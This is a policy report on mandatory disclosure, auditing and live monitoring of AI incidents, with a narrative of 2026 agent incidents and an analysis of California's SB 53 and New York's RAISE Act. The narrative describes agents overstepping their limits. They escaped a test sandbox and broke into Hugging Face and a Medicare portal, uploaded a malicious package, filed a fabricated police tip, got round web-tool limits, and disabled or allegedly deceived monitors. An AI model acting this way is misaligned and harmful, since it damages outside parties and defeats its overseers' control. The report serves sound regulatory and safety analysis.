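# Mandatory disclosure of extreme AI outcomes and live monitoring of deployed systems: design questions for regulators

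## The three duties: disclosure, audit and live monitoring

Governments that regulate artificial intelligence (AI) need to learn about failures that appear only after a system is in service, and three duties can provide that information. A disclosure duty requires a company to tell an authority, and sometimes the people harmed, when a severe event occurs. An audit duty requires it to undergo periodic examination by someone other than the team that built the system. A live monitoring duty requires it to track the system while it runs, using software (a live monitor) that reads inputs, outputs or actions and blocks or flags some of them. Each duty can fall on the developer, which builds the system, or on the deployer, which uses it in its own work.

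Companies also test their systems before release, but tests cover only the failures that testers thought of. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) lists several things that tests miss, including attacks, unforeseen uses and behaviour that emerges only after deployment. Yet compulsory disclosure is unusual. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) counted 27 provisions that impose or recommend a reporting duty, and 78 confirmed absences of such a provision. Australia and the United Kingdom each had more than 40 AI provisions, of which two concerned serious incidents.

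### One failure from event to remedy

An invented case shows how the duties differ. A state benefits agency uses an AI agent, an AI system that carries out multi-step tasks using tools such as a browser or a command line. The agent looks up each recipient's wages in an employers' database and stops the payment if the wages exceed the legal limit. On an ordinary day it stops about 50 payments, all correctly. On 1 March the database switches from listing weekly wages to listing monthly wages. The agent still converts each figure from weekly to monthly, so it overstates wages about fourfold. Most recipients have no wages and are unaffected, but the agent now stops a further 40 payments a day to people who still qualify.

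An AI system can fail without an intrusion or a crash. Existing guidance on computer incidents fits such failures badly, and the US standards institute NIST is considering a separate part for them, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* (2026).

On 31 March a caseworker compares three complaints and finds the error. The detection delay, the time from event to discovery, is 30 days, and by then 1,200 households have missed a payment. A live monitor might have found the error sooner, depending on what it checked. Software that checks each action against the agency's rules would pass all 1,200, because every record shows wages above the limit and a payment stopped. A monitor that counts stopped payments per day would show 90 on 1 March, up from 50, and could raise an alarm that evening. It is not unusual for a person to find the error. Sidhu and colleagues cite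 an analysis of failures in cloud services for generative AI in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. Those were faults in running a service, so the share among wrongful decisions could well differ.

To find the cause, the agency needs a log, which is an automatic, time-stamped record of what a system received, decided and did. The log lists one recipient's wages as 300 dollars on 28 February and 1,300 dollars on 1 March, with the same conversion applied to both. Without the log, the agency would know that people had lost money but would have to reopen every decision by hand to find out why.

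Someone must then classify the event. An incident is an event in which an AI system caused harm or broke a limit set on it, and the missed payments qualify. If a clerk had instead spotted one wrongful stop on 2 March and reversed it before payday, that would have been a near miss, an event that did not become an incident but could foreseeably have done so. Either kind of event must be reported only if it meets a trigger, the condition written into the rule. If the trigger is death or serious injury, the agency may not have to report. If it is the wrongful loss of a legal entitlement, the agency must file either one report or 1,200, depending on whether a recurring failure counts as one incident or many. There is no settled rule for this, and Sidhu and colleagues list it as an open problem.

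If a trigger applies and the agency's lawyers take 12 days to file, those 12 days are the notification delay, the time from discovery to telling the authority or victim. Legal deadlines tend to govern only this delay. The US Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022, for example, allows 72 hours from when an operator becomes aware of an attack, so an operator that takes a month to become aware has not broken the deadline. In TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* (2026), an executive at a security vendor writes that a false tip from an Anthropic model to Philadelphia police went undetected for 72 days and that OpenAI notified Australia 84 days after a breach. The 72 days are detection delay, while the 84 days include both detection and notification delay.

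A report can help agencies other than the one that files it. If four other agencies use the same agent with the same database, the first agency's monitor and log do not protect those agencies' recipients, but a report to a common authority would let that authority warn all four.

The audit works on another timescale. In January, an auditor would have found no wrongful stops, since there were none, but could have found that the agent never checked the units of its input. An auditor in June could have checked a sample of stopped payments against each person's real wages and found the error three months late. After the report, an auditor or investigator can also test whether the repair keeps working. To remedy the error, the agency repays the households and tells them why the money stopped, and whoever maintains the agent adds the missing check for every customer.

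### Two senses of "extreme"

Rules that require a report after a single occurrence are aimed at extreme outcomes. This is a working term with no legal definition, and it covers harm, or loss of control over an AI system, severe enough that even one case should be reported. "Extreme" has two meanings that are easy to confuse: that the harm is great, or that a result is rare and far from the system's normal behaviour, whether or not it hurts anyone.

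*Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns* (Gailmard, Spence and colleagues, 2025) describes how the US Food and Drug Administration sorts adverse events from drugs and devices by severity and, separately, by whether they were unexpected, meaning that nobody had documented them before. A "black swan" is both severe and unexpected. In *Algorithmic Black Swans* (2024), the legal scholar Kolt takes the term from Nassim Taleb's work on financial crises and uses it to mean an event of enormous impact that is hard to predict beforehand and easy to explain afterwards.

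A trigger based on harm misses dangerous behaviour that has hurt no one yet. A developer may see its model give a user real help with a chemical weapon, or may find that a thief has copied the model's weights, the numbers that make the model work. Any harm will then happen outside the developer's systems, where the developer cannot observe it. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) argues that a report should not wait for confirmed harm when there is little time to intervene, severe and irreversible harm is likely, and no single party can see both the cause and the effect. Similarly, World Health Organization rules already require a country to report even a single case of smallpox. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* reports that US federal guidance of October 2026 also defines a control incident by behaviour, namely significant actions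 that an agent takes without instruction and against its operator's limits.

A trigger based on deviation has the opposite gap, because it misses errors that are present from the start. Had the benefits agent misread wages from its first day, 90 stops a day would have been its normal behaviour, and a monitor looking for change would have raised no alarm for years. It would also have raised a false alarm whenever lawmakers lowered the income limit. Only a comparison with an outside standard, such as the auditor's check against real wages, would expose the error. Gomez and colleagues call steady harms like this "standing conditions". Their main example is psychological harm from chatbots, which has no specific start date. OpenAI reported that about 0.07% of weekly ChatGPT users, some 500,000 people, showed risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thinking.

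A trigger that assesses each event separately also misses small harms that add up, such as the wrongly stopped payments and the wave of non-consensual sexual images from the chatbot Grok, which peaked at about 6,700 an hour. Gomez and colleagues rate a single image at 2 or 3 on a five-point severity scale and the whole wave at 4 or 5. But no single category of harm reached 4 when they applied the scale's numerical descriptors, and the scale has no method for adding categories together. They applied eight criteria of their own design to ten selected incidents, so the study can show that such gaps exist but not how common they are.

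Two practices from finance address these problems. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act requires financial firms to group computer failures that share a root cause and measure the group by clients affected, duration and cost. Under a rule like that, the agency would have had one failure affecting 1,200 households for a month. Banks also set a tolerance for fraud losses and escalate when losses exceed it. Gomez and colleagues propose the same for standing harms, with escalation when their rate, severity or distribution changes abnormally. Their proposal depends on everyone counting the same thing, which AI companies do not yet do.

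### Why governments compel reports

The argument for requiring these reports by law, rather than leaving them voluntary, is that the company holding the information usually loses by sharing it. According to Gailmard and colleagues, disclosure can bring legal liability, closer regulatory scrutiny, reputational damage and competitive disadvantage. Regulators also know much less than the firms. For instance, the head of Anthropic warned publicly about AI and biological weapons, but the internal studies behind the warning stayed unpublished.

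Kolt adds the economic argument that AI developers will spend too little on preventing harm because they bear only a fraction of the harm they may cause. If an AI tool writes code with a security hole, for example, the programmer who used the tool suffers a little, while the people who later run the program suffer most and have little recourse against the tool's developer. Each victim may lose too little to sue, and in the worst cases the total may exceed what any company or insurer could pay. Kolt lists compulsory disclosure as one way for policymakers to get information, alongside government testing and whistleblower protection.

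Voluntary reporting schemes have a mixed record. The Aviation Safety Reporting System, open to US pilots and other aviation staff, has received more than two million reports since 1975. The railway scheme modelled on it signed up 23 of some 800 railroad companies. Wei and Heim (2026) describe both schemes in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*. They doubt that a voluntary AI scheme would match aviation's success, because AI developers compete hard over technical secrets and have almost no labour unions to act as partners. In support of mandatory reporting, they cite a 2023 study by Kesari of American data-breach laws, which found that consumer complaints of identity theft fell by 10.1% on average where firms had to report breaches to the state attorney general. This is evidence of less harm, which is rarer than evidence of more reports, but it comes from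 data security, and the explanation that firms take more care because they must disclose breaches is a conjecture.

### Seven choices in designing a reporting system

A legislature that chooses a mandatory scheme still has to make most of the design decisions. Wei and Heim studied incident reporting in nine safety-critical American industries: nuclear power, aviation, pesticides, pharmaceuticals, cybersecurity, dams, rail, workplace safety and healthcare. They sort the decisions under seven headings, and the last column adds the invented benefits case.

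| Choice | Options | In the benefits case |
|---|---|---|
| Policy goal | Safety learning; accountability for harm | Repair the agent everywhere, or penalise whoever failed to check it |
| Who reports, and to whom | Users, victims, third parties, companies, employees, governments | The agency, the developer or a household |
| Type of incident | Safety, rights, security | Chiefly rights: people lost a legal entitlement |
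| Stage of risk | Hazard, situation, near miss, harm event | No unit check; changed database; a stop reversed before payday; a missed payment |
| Enforcement | Voluntary, mandatory | Whether the agency may keep silent |
| Anonymity | Open, confidential, anonymous | Whether the caseworker can report without her employer knowing |
| After the report | Information sharing, public disclosure, audit, regulatory action | A warning to the other agencies, or a penalty for the first |

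The first choice, between learning and accountability, constrains the others. Systems that pursue both are rare, because people do not volunteer their mistakes to an office that can fine them. In aviation, NASA, which has no power over airlines, runs the voluntary reporting system, and the aviation regulator may not use reports made to that system for enforcement, with certain exceptions. Wei and Heim conclude that a government with both goals may need separate systems. They also found that most safety reporting systems do not accept reports of rights violations, so a benefits agency that copied one of them might have nowhere to report such a violation.

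It matters who reports incidents because no one party sees them all. In the longer version of the paper, Wei and Heim (2025) cite an emergency-room study in which staff reports usually identified new incidents, but patients, families and risk managers also identified some. *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* (2024), from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, found that voluntary reporting in healthcare had missed incidents and produced data that nobody could compare. It recommended combining compulsory, voluntary and public channels, and having an independent agency investigate significant cases.

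The wording of a disclosure mandate determines which incidents firms must report. Some state breach laws exempted encrypted data, and firms reported nothing even when thieves had also taken the encryption key. States that closed this loophole saw 13.1% fewer consumer complaints about breaches, according to the same study by Kesari.

### The case against broad duties

The main objection is that a duty to report everything that might matter works against the regulator's own purpose by making dangerous events harder to find. Wei and Heim cite an estimate from medicine that near misses occur up to 300 times as often as harm events. At that rate, an authority that receives every report would have to read up to 300 about near misses for each one about actual harm, and it will have few people to do it. The US AI Safety Institute, then the federal body for testing advanced models, had $10 million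 for fiscal year 2024, which Gailmard and colleagues compare with a single $4 billion investment in Anthropic. The reports may also be hard to interpret because they seldom include the total number of decisions a system made, and fifty complaints in a thousand decisions is a far higher rate than fifty in a billion.

Overlapping reporting requirements add to firms' costs. In cybersecurity, 22 US federal agencies run at least 45 reporting requirements, some of them duplicates. Reports also create legal risk, and Wei and Heim note that some firms deliberately keep less documentation for fear that it will surface in court. A disclosure duty without a duty to keep logs can therefore lead firms to record less of the evidence it was meant to produce. Kolt concedes that regulation may discourage innovation and that heavy restrictions could also slow work on safety tools. No one in this literature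 has shown that the benefits exceed the costs. Wei and Heim say that they made no full cost-benefit analysis and that other measures might serve learning or accountability better.

Kolt responds by giving more weight to worst cases. Where nobody can assign probabilities, he draws on the maximin principle, under which a regulator chooses the policy whose worst outcome is least bad. This supports having some duty to report catastrophic risks. The case for a broad duty is much weaker, because an office that receives too many minor reports may overlook the catastrophic risk, and the worst outcome would then be worse than under a narrower duty.

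Gailmard and colleagues accept most of the objection but still favour mandatory reporting. They would at first require reports only for a short, clear list of high-severity events, leave lesser harms to voluntary reporting, and widen the list as the regulator gains capacity, as the FDA did with its Sentinel programme for monitoring drug safety. They admit that a narrow start could draw scarce resources towards speculative harms. It would also leave out the benefits agency's 1,200 missed payments, because no household lost enough for its case to count as severe. Unless the rule added the cases together, the regulator would hear of them only if the agency, the caseworker or one of the families chose to report them.

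## The AI agent incidents of 2026 and how long they took to be reported

Between July and October 2026, four AI developers (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta) disclosed that agents they were training or testing had taken unauthorised actions, often on other organisations' computer systems. A security executive writing in TechRadar counts about 30 disclosed incidents, roughly half of which affected an outside party. He thinks the true number is probably above 80, but this is one person's estimate. Most of the cases below have dates given by a company, a victim or a government.

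### Hugging Face, July

In July OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit security flaws, with some safeguards switched off to measure the models' full ability. The tests ran in a sandbox, an isolated environment meant to keep the agents off the open internet. According to OpenAI's technical report of 26 August, agents got out of the sandbox on 8 July and began searching Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other developers, for material that might help them solve the test. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face's live infrastructure, ran code on 41 of the server processes that deliver its datasets, downloaded four private code repositories and obtained some internal data.

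Hugging Face detected the intrusion on its own and published an account on 16 July. OpenAI got in touch the next day, but only as a customer worried about its own data. On 19 July, one of OpenAI's security tools raised an alert about a group of agents gaining control of parts of OpenAI's own network. While investigating, staff found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and asked Hugging Face to revoke them. Hugging Face had already revoked two of them and had seen the name of an OpenAI server in its own investigation. The programmer Simon Willison, who drew up a timeline from a talk OpenAI gave in August, concludes that OpenAI learned of its responsibility only through this exchange (Willison, 2026, *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*). If Hugging Face had not noticed the intrusion, OpenAI might have taken much longer to make the connection.

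Around 26 May, weeks before the break-in, an OpenAI team saw agents leaving each other messages and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, and the staff on call advised that the test did not need to stop. On 5 July staff found that agents had taken administrator control of the server that supplied software to the tests. They shut it down and told its maker, JFrog, about the flaw the next day. The tests resumed on 7 July, four days before the break-in. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these events as signs that OpenAI missed or failed to act on, and OpenAI concedes that some of them could have led to an earlier response.

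A reporting rule triggered by harm to an outsider would probably have produced no report before 11 July, while one triggered by agents breaking their limits could have produced a report on 26 May, 46 days earlier. OpenAI told JFrog about the flaw in its product within a day, as is customary among software companies. There was no comparable recipient for a report about the behaviour of the agents that exploited the flaw.

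METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study risks from AI systems, published a separate 91-page analysis. OpenAI requested the analysis and limited it to the events of 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). The tests resumed on 7 July, so the analysis does not cover the earlier alerts or the decision to carry on, and the public account of both depends on OpenAI's own report.

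### The Medicare portal, June

Another OpenAI agent had entered an Australian government website three weeks before the Hugging Face break-in, but the public did not hear of it until late September. Services Australia, the agency responsible for the public health insurance scheme Medicare, runs the site, a portal for Medicare statistics. OpenAI had asked an internal agent, which lacked the usual safeguards of its public models, to research medical spending. Early on 19 June the agent tried and failed to get non-public data from a different health agency, then broke into the Medicare portal and retrieved both public and non-public data. OpenAI later told Services Australia that the agent had read parts of the program files and settings and created a small test file on the server. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records. Australia's defence minister said that the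 portal held only aggregate figures, according to The Insider's *ИИ-агент OpenAI взломал портал австралийской системы здравоохранения Medicare*.

The best record of what followed is almost 100 pages of emails and text messages, which a minister tabled in parliament at a senator's request. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the dates from them. OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August, after a review of billions of past training and evaluation runs. It emailed Services Australia at 2:42 am on 10 September.

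The email described a "security vulnerability" and went to an inbox for security tips from the public, where nobody looked at it for almost 36 hours. Staff confirmed the flaw on 15 September. The prime minister's office and the national cyber security coordinator learned of the breach nine days after the email arrived. Under a legal deadline, the notice would normally count as given on 10 September, although nobody who could act on it had seen it by then. A rule therefore has to specify which office receives a report as well as how soon it must be sent.

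Prime Minister Anthony Albanese made the breach public on 24 September, Australian time. He criticised OpenAI's delay and said the investigation would also examine why the government's own systems did not detect it (Cyprus Mail, *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal*, 2026).

### Anthropic's tests, disclosed in July and October

On 30 July, nine days after OpenAI's first public statement about Hugging Face, Anthropic announced that its Claude models had broken into three outside organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests earlier in the year. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports the company's explanation that a misunderstanding with a testing partner had left the test environment connected to the internet. One model, Mythos 5, also uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public library from which most Python software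 is installed. A security vendor and 14 other systems installed it, according to TechRadar.

Anthropic kept searching its records and widened the search to less serious cases. It published the results on 9 October in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). Models had run commands on a server through a basic software flaw, submitted sensitive forms on real websites, accessed data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to get around limits on a web tool. Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal. It did not name the organisations, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems, so the two best-known cases became public through other channels.

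In one incident, a research model was meant to fill in a practice copy of a government visa application form. When the practice copy was unavailable, the model found the real form and submitted that. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Reveals Claude AI Model Went Rogue, Submitted Fake Tip To Police* quotes a State Department spokesman who said that Anthropic's agents had filed 20 visa applications, all incomplete, and that the department had processed none of them. Reports disagree by a year about when 19 of the applications were filed, and therefore about how long detection took. HuffPost Greece's *AI agent της Anthropic υπέβαλε 20 αιτήσεις για βίζα στις ΗΠΑ* puts one application in May 2026 and the other 19 in August 2026. PJ Media's *AI Filed 20 Visa Applications. Trump’s White House Wants Answers* (2026), from a partisan outlet, cites a State Department official as saying that the 19 date from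 August 2025.

The other case is the false tip to the Philadelphia police. Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller Anthropic model, was performing example tasks on randomly chosen web pages, one of which was about an unsolved murder. On 18 July it submitted a tip saying the sender recalled someone "matching the description" near a street named on the page, although the page described no suspect. The site's spam filter stopped the tip before any investigator saw it.

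### Google's test, May

Much less is public about Google. During a test in May, its Gemini model gained access to the systems of three real companies, and Google took roughly four months to confirm it, according to TechRadar. Neither TechRadar nor The Insider reports when Google discovered the breach or notified the companies. Without those dates, outsiders cannot tell whether Google found the breach late or found it early and kept quiet, and the two failures call for different rules.

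### The two delays compared

Each delay in the table is measured from the first day of the event. For Anthropic's July disclosure, the discovery date is inferred from a letter in which the Office of Rep. Casar, a US congressman, asks what Anthropic's staff had noticed before 23 July.

| Incident | Event | Developer discovers | Victim or authority told | Made public | Detection delay | Notification delay |
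|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face (OpenAI) | 11–13 July | 20 July | 20 July | 16 July by the victim, 21 July by OpenAI | 9 days | Same day |
| Medicare portal (OpenAI) | 19 June | By 12 August | 10 September | 24 September | Up to 54 days | At least 29 days |
| Police tip (Anthropic) | 18 July | 28 September | 7 October | 9 October | 72 days | 9 days |
| One visa form (Anthropic) | May 2026 | Late September | 8–9 October | 9 October | 4 to 5 months | 1 to 2½ weeks |
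| 19 visa forms (Anthropic) | August 2026 or August 2025 | Late September | 8–9 October | 9 October | 3 to 9 weeks, or about 13 months | 1 to 2½ weeks |
| Three organisations (Anthropic) | Earlier in 2026, one in June | About 23 July | No date given | 30 July | At least 3 weeks | Unknown |
| Three companies (Google) | May | No date given | No date given | About September | Unknown | Unknown |

The reported figure of 72 days between the police tip and its discovery is correct. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip* includes the police department's statement, which dates the tip to 18 July and its discovery to 28 September. The police did not hear about it for another nine days, 81 days after the tip, so the "two-month delay" the department complained about was closer to three months.

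The figure of 84 days between the Medicare breach and OpenAI's notice is one day too high. The interval from 19 June to 10 September is 83 days, and it is the same in American time, where both dates fall a day earlier. Someone may have counted from 18 June, the American date of the breach, to 10 September, the Australian date of the email. It is also 84 days from 19 June to 11 September, when Services Australia first looked at the message. The error is trivial here, but under a 72-hour deadline, a one-day disagreement about when the period starts or ends could decide whether a company had broken the law.

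In the cases with usable dates, most of the delay usually came before the company discovered the incident. If OpenAI and Anthropic had faced a 72-hour reporting deadline starting at discovery, like the one in the US law on attacks on critical infrastructure, Services Australia would have been told at least 26 days sooner and the Philadelphia police six days sooner. The deadline would not have shortened the 54 and 72 days before discovery. Shortening those periods requires a duty to search for incidents, which is harder to write because regulators must specify how thoroughly and how often companies have to search.

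Evidence can also be lost during long delays. According to a TechRadar article, organisations typically keep access logs for 90 days. On that schedule, Services Australia's logs from 19 June would have expired on 17 September, two days after its staff confirmed the flaw. The companies that Gemini entered in May could have lost their logs before Google confirmed anything.

### Who found the incidents, and why they came out

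Only Hugging Face is known to have caught an intrusion before the developer did. In the Medicare case and in Anthropic's cases, the developer found the event by reviewing old records. The Philadelphia spam filter worked, but it gave the police no reason to suspect an AI model. Outside researchers identified at least one case. The Insider's *ИИ-модель Anthropic отправила в полицию ложную наводку по делу об убийстве* reports that Transluce, a research laboratory, recorded a failed attack on the US Department of Education's website by agents presumably linked to OpenAI. The press was the first to report the visa applications, and the police department announced the false tip.

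Anthropic and OpenAI, the two companies that published detailed reports, both describe doing so as a choice. Anthropic writes that it believes in being transparent about what its models do in testing and use, and OpenAI writes that it wants to share lessons with the industry. Neither company mentions a statute in its explanation. The White House declared notification compulsory on 9 October, but only after Anthropic had come forward, and it did not name a penalty.

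Voluntary disclosure produced a good deal of information in these months, and one company's disclosure may have prompted another's. Anthropic began its review in July, the same month OpenAI made its disclosure, and had results to announce by the end of the month. But a developer that never searched its old runs would have had nothing to disclose and would have looked safer than one that did. The number of incidents a company reports is therefore a poor measure of how it behaves.

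### Testing and deployment

Nearly all of these events happened while a company was training or testing a model, so a reporting duty limited to deployed systems would not have covered them. The model chiefly responsible for the Hugging Face intrusion was an internal research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release, so such a duty would never have applied to it.

Attaching the duty to the model instead of the use would cover somewhat more incidents. GPT-5.6 Sol, which also took part in the intrusion, and Claude Haiku 4.5, which sent the police tip, were both commercially available, but the copies that caused the trouble were running in tests. One of Anthropic's cases happened during internal work rather than a test or a customer's use. Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* reports that Mythos 5 queried a state agency's database without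 paying the required fee while an Anthropic researcher was using it. To cover all of these cases, a rule would have to apply to training, evaluation and the developer's own internal use.

One practical reason trouble appears at this stage is that developers remove safeguards in some tests to learn what a model can do without them. The agents that entered Hugging Face ran without the guardrails OpenAI uses in its public products, which the company says would have flagged their activity as unsafe. Anthropic, quoted in PBS News' *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing*, argues that safety testing comes before release because nobody yet knows what the model can do. That uncertainty is a good reason to run such tests and for a regulator to want to hear when one goes wrong.

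Containment can also limit what a developer learns about its models. After its October findings, Anthropic cut live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it can confirm that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour. Some of those evaluations had deliberately used real websites to test how Claude handles real tasks, so for now Anthropic knows less about its performance on them.

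Developers found most of these cases by searching their own training and test records, so the lack of cases from deployment doesn't show that deployed agents behave better. TechRadar's writer points out that when a customer runs an agent, the developer can see what the agent said and which tools it called, but only the customer can see what those calls did. A customer's logs may therefore contain an incident that nobody is looking for.

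### Losses of control or badly contained tests

People disagree about what kind of failure these incidents were, and some see them as ordinary engineering mistakes. Fox Business' *Anthropic says AI models accessed systems of 3 real organizations during testing* reports Anthropic's explanation that Claude had been told it was in a closed simulation, and so mistook real organisations for part of a "capture-the-flag" exercise, a contest in which players break into dummy systems. The same behaviour would have hurt nobody in a properly sealed environment. Adrien Carreira, who helped write the technical review by Hugging Face, the victim of the July intrusion, similarly told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and had behaved somewhat cautiously.

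Anthropic's September assessment of the same incidents makes this account hard to accept in full. It found that Claude tended to disregard or misread evidence that it was on the real internet, and that it was willing to take harmful actions in narrow pursuit of a task. The company was most concerned about Mythos 5, which had gone to great lengths to get its malicious package onto PyPI. A wrong setting explains how the model could reach PyPI, but not why it persisted. The engineering account is also incomplete. According to Casar's letter, Anthropic had not answered whether anyone at the company or at Irregular, a firm involved in the tests, had noticed unusual network traffic before 23 July, or whether anyone was responsible for reading the network logs.

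The OpenAI cases fit the engineering account less well, because the agents got past barriers that were in place. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) calls their actions "misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks". But containment was also poor, since OpenAI had found agents in control of the software server days earlier and restarted the tests. Misalignment and poor containment both describe that incident, and the choice between them mostly affects who gets blamed and what gets fixed.

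If loss of control triggers reporting, a developer that regards an event as a configuration error can decide that it has nothing to report. The October federal guidance tries to avoid this by defining a control incident by the agent's behaviour, whatever the cause. Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, thinks the visa applications look like a control incident, since the model left a practice environment for a live government process. The police tip is less clear, because Claude's instructions in that test ruled out logging in and sharing personal information but did not forbid submitting a form. The model may therefore have broken none of its limits when it invented evidence in a murder case.

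## California and New York: reporting thresholds set by deaths and dollars

California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, already required AI developers to report critical safety incidents when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. The state believed the break-in did not meet the law's reporting threshold, according to Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act uses almost the same definitions and takes effect on 1 January 2027. Each law has four conditions that can trigger a report. Three require a death, an injury or more than $1 billion in damage, and no public account of the 2026 incidents mentions any of these.

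### Who must report

Both laws apply to frontier models, meaning general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, including any later fine-tuning. Anyone who has trained such a model, or started to, is a frontier developer and must report critical safety incidents. A frontier developer counts as large if it and its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), which contains the statute's text, shows that SB 53 allows fines for failing to report only against large developers. Deployers have no duty to report under either law, so neither would cover the benefits agency in the earlier example.

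These thresholds are designed to exclude most of the industry. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) cited outside estimates that only a few models exceeded the computing threshold that year. Claude Haiku 4.5, the smaller model that sent the false police tip, may fall below it. California encourages developers to report incidents involving smaller models but does not require them to.

Neither law limits incident reports to models that the public can use, and a developer must state whether an incident involved internal use. Both reporting duties therefore extend to training and testing, where most of the 2026 incidents happened.

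### What counts as a critical safety incident

The definition depends on "catastrophic risk", a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute materially to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it; or evading the control of its developer or user. The statute requires both the listed conduct and harm on that scale, though some news reports, including CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026), treat the weapons and the death toll as alternatives.

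A critical safety incident is any one of four events, which lawyers would call the limbs of the definition:

- Weights limb: someone accesses, alters or copies a frontier model's weights without authorisation, and death or bodily injury results.
- Catastrophe limb: harm results from "the materialization of a catastrophic risk".
- Loss-of-control limb: loss of control of a frontier model causes death or bodily injury.
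- Deception limb: a frontier model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk. A test designed to produce this behaviour does not count.

New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* contains the same four limbs.

The limbs set very different thresholds. If a developer loses control of a model and one person breaks an arm as a result, the developer must report it. If a model working alone carries out a cyberattack that causes $900 million in losses and injures nobody, the developer need not report it unless the model also deceived the developer. If someone uses a model's expert advice to build a chemical weapon and kills 40 people, the developer need not report that either, because the toll is too low for the catastrophe limb and nobody lost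 control of the model. This assumes that a risk of more than 50 casualties "materializes" only when there are more than 50 casualties, which is the most natural reading. A court might read the catastrophe limb more broadly, so that a weapon capable of killing thousands would qualify even if it killed 40.

SB 53's reporting chapter makes the theft of a model's weights reportable only if somebody is hurt. Its separate chapter on whistleblowers has a similar provision that also counts damage to property.

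According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), legislators responded to opponents' concerns by limiting some types of critical safety incident to those that cause actual harm. They also cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million, raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million and dropped independent audits that would have begun in 2030. Winshell (2025), in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*, attributes the weakening of the bill to lobbying by the technology industry.

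The first version of New York's law, which Counsel Stack reproduces, required large developers to disclose every "safety incident" affecting a frontier model within 72 hours. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 but objected that it imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). In March 2026 she signed a replacement that adopted California's definitions.

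### The 2026 incidents, limb by limb

The table applies these definitions to the known facts. New York's law was not yet in force, so the New York result is hypothetical. The model-weights and loss-of-control criteria share a column because both require an injury.

| Incident | Catastrophe limb | Weights and loss-of-control limbs | Deception limb | Reportable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face (OpenAI) | Listed conduct, but no loss near $1 billion reported | No injury | Arguable | No, in the state's view |
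| Medicare portal (OpenAI) | Listed conduct, but no such loss | No injury | No deception of OpenAI reported | No |
| German website (OpenAI) | Listed conduct, but no such loss reported | No injury reported | No deception of OpenAI reported | No |
| Three organisations (Anthropic) | Listed conduct, but no such loss reported | No injury | No deception of Anthropic reported | No |
| Outside companies' systems (Google, Meta) | Probably listed conduct, but no such loss reported | No injury reported | Too little published to tell | No, on the known facts |
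| Visa forms (Anthropic) | Perhaps evaded control, but no such loss | No injury | Misled the government, not Anthropic | No |
| Police tip (Anthropic) | Neither the conduct nor the loss | No injury | Misled the police, not Anthropic | No, and the model may be too small |
| Link shorteners used to get round a web tool's limits (Anthropic) | No such loss | No injury | Arguable, but little sign of catastrophic risk | Probably not; turns on "deceptive techniques" |
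| Monitoring disabled by internal agents (OpenAI, reported in October) | No such loss reported | No injury reported | Strongest candidate | Turns on "deceptive techniques" and "materially increased"; the deadline turns on "discover" |

None of the incidents is clearly reportable. The Hugging Face break-in matched two of the three kinds of conduct in the definition of catastrophic risk, because the agents carried out a cyberattack without human oversight and evaded OpenAI's control. It fell outside the catastrophic-risk category of reportable incidents only because the harm was too small. The same is true of most of the other break-ins. Mission Local, which published Pho's article, reports that SB 53 also did not cover the Anthropic and Meta incidents or the hijacking of a German website in May.

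### When a model deceives its developer

Only the deception criterion can be met before anyone is hurt. It is also the hardest to apply, because neither statute defines "deceptive techniques" or gives a baseline for "materially increased catastrophic risk".

The Hugging Face agents escaped their sandbox through a software flaw, which doesn't require deceiving anyone, but concealing the escape from a monitor would be deception. In November, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the attack. The Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) quotes his allegation that the company's models "conceal and attempt to deceive monitors about their misbehavior". The allegation concerns OpenAI's models in general, and no court has tested it. If it is also true of the July agents, the case for a report is much stronger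 than the state's first assessment suggested.

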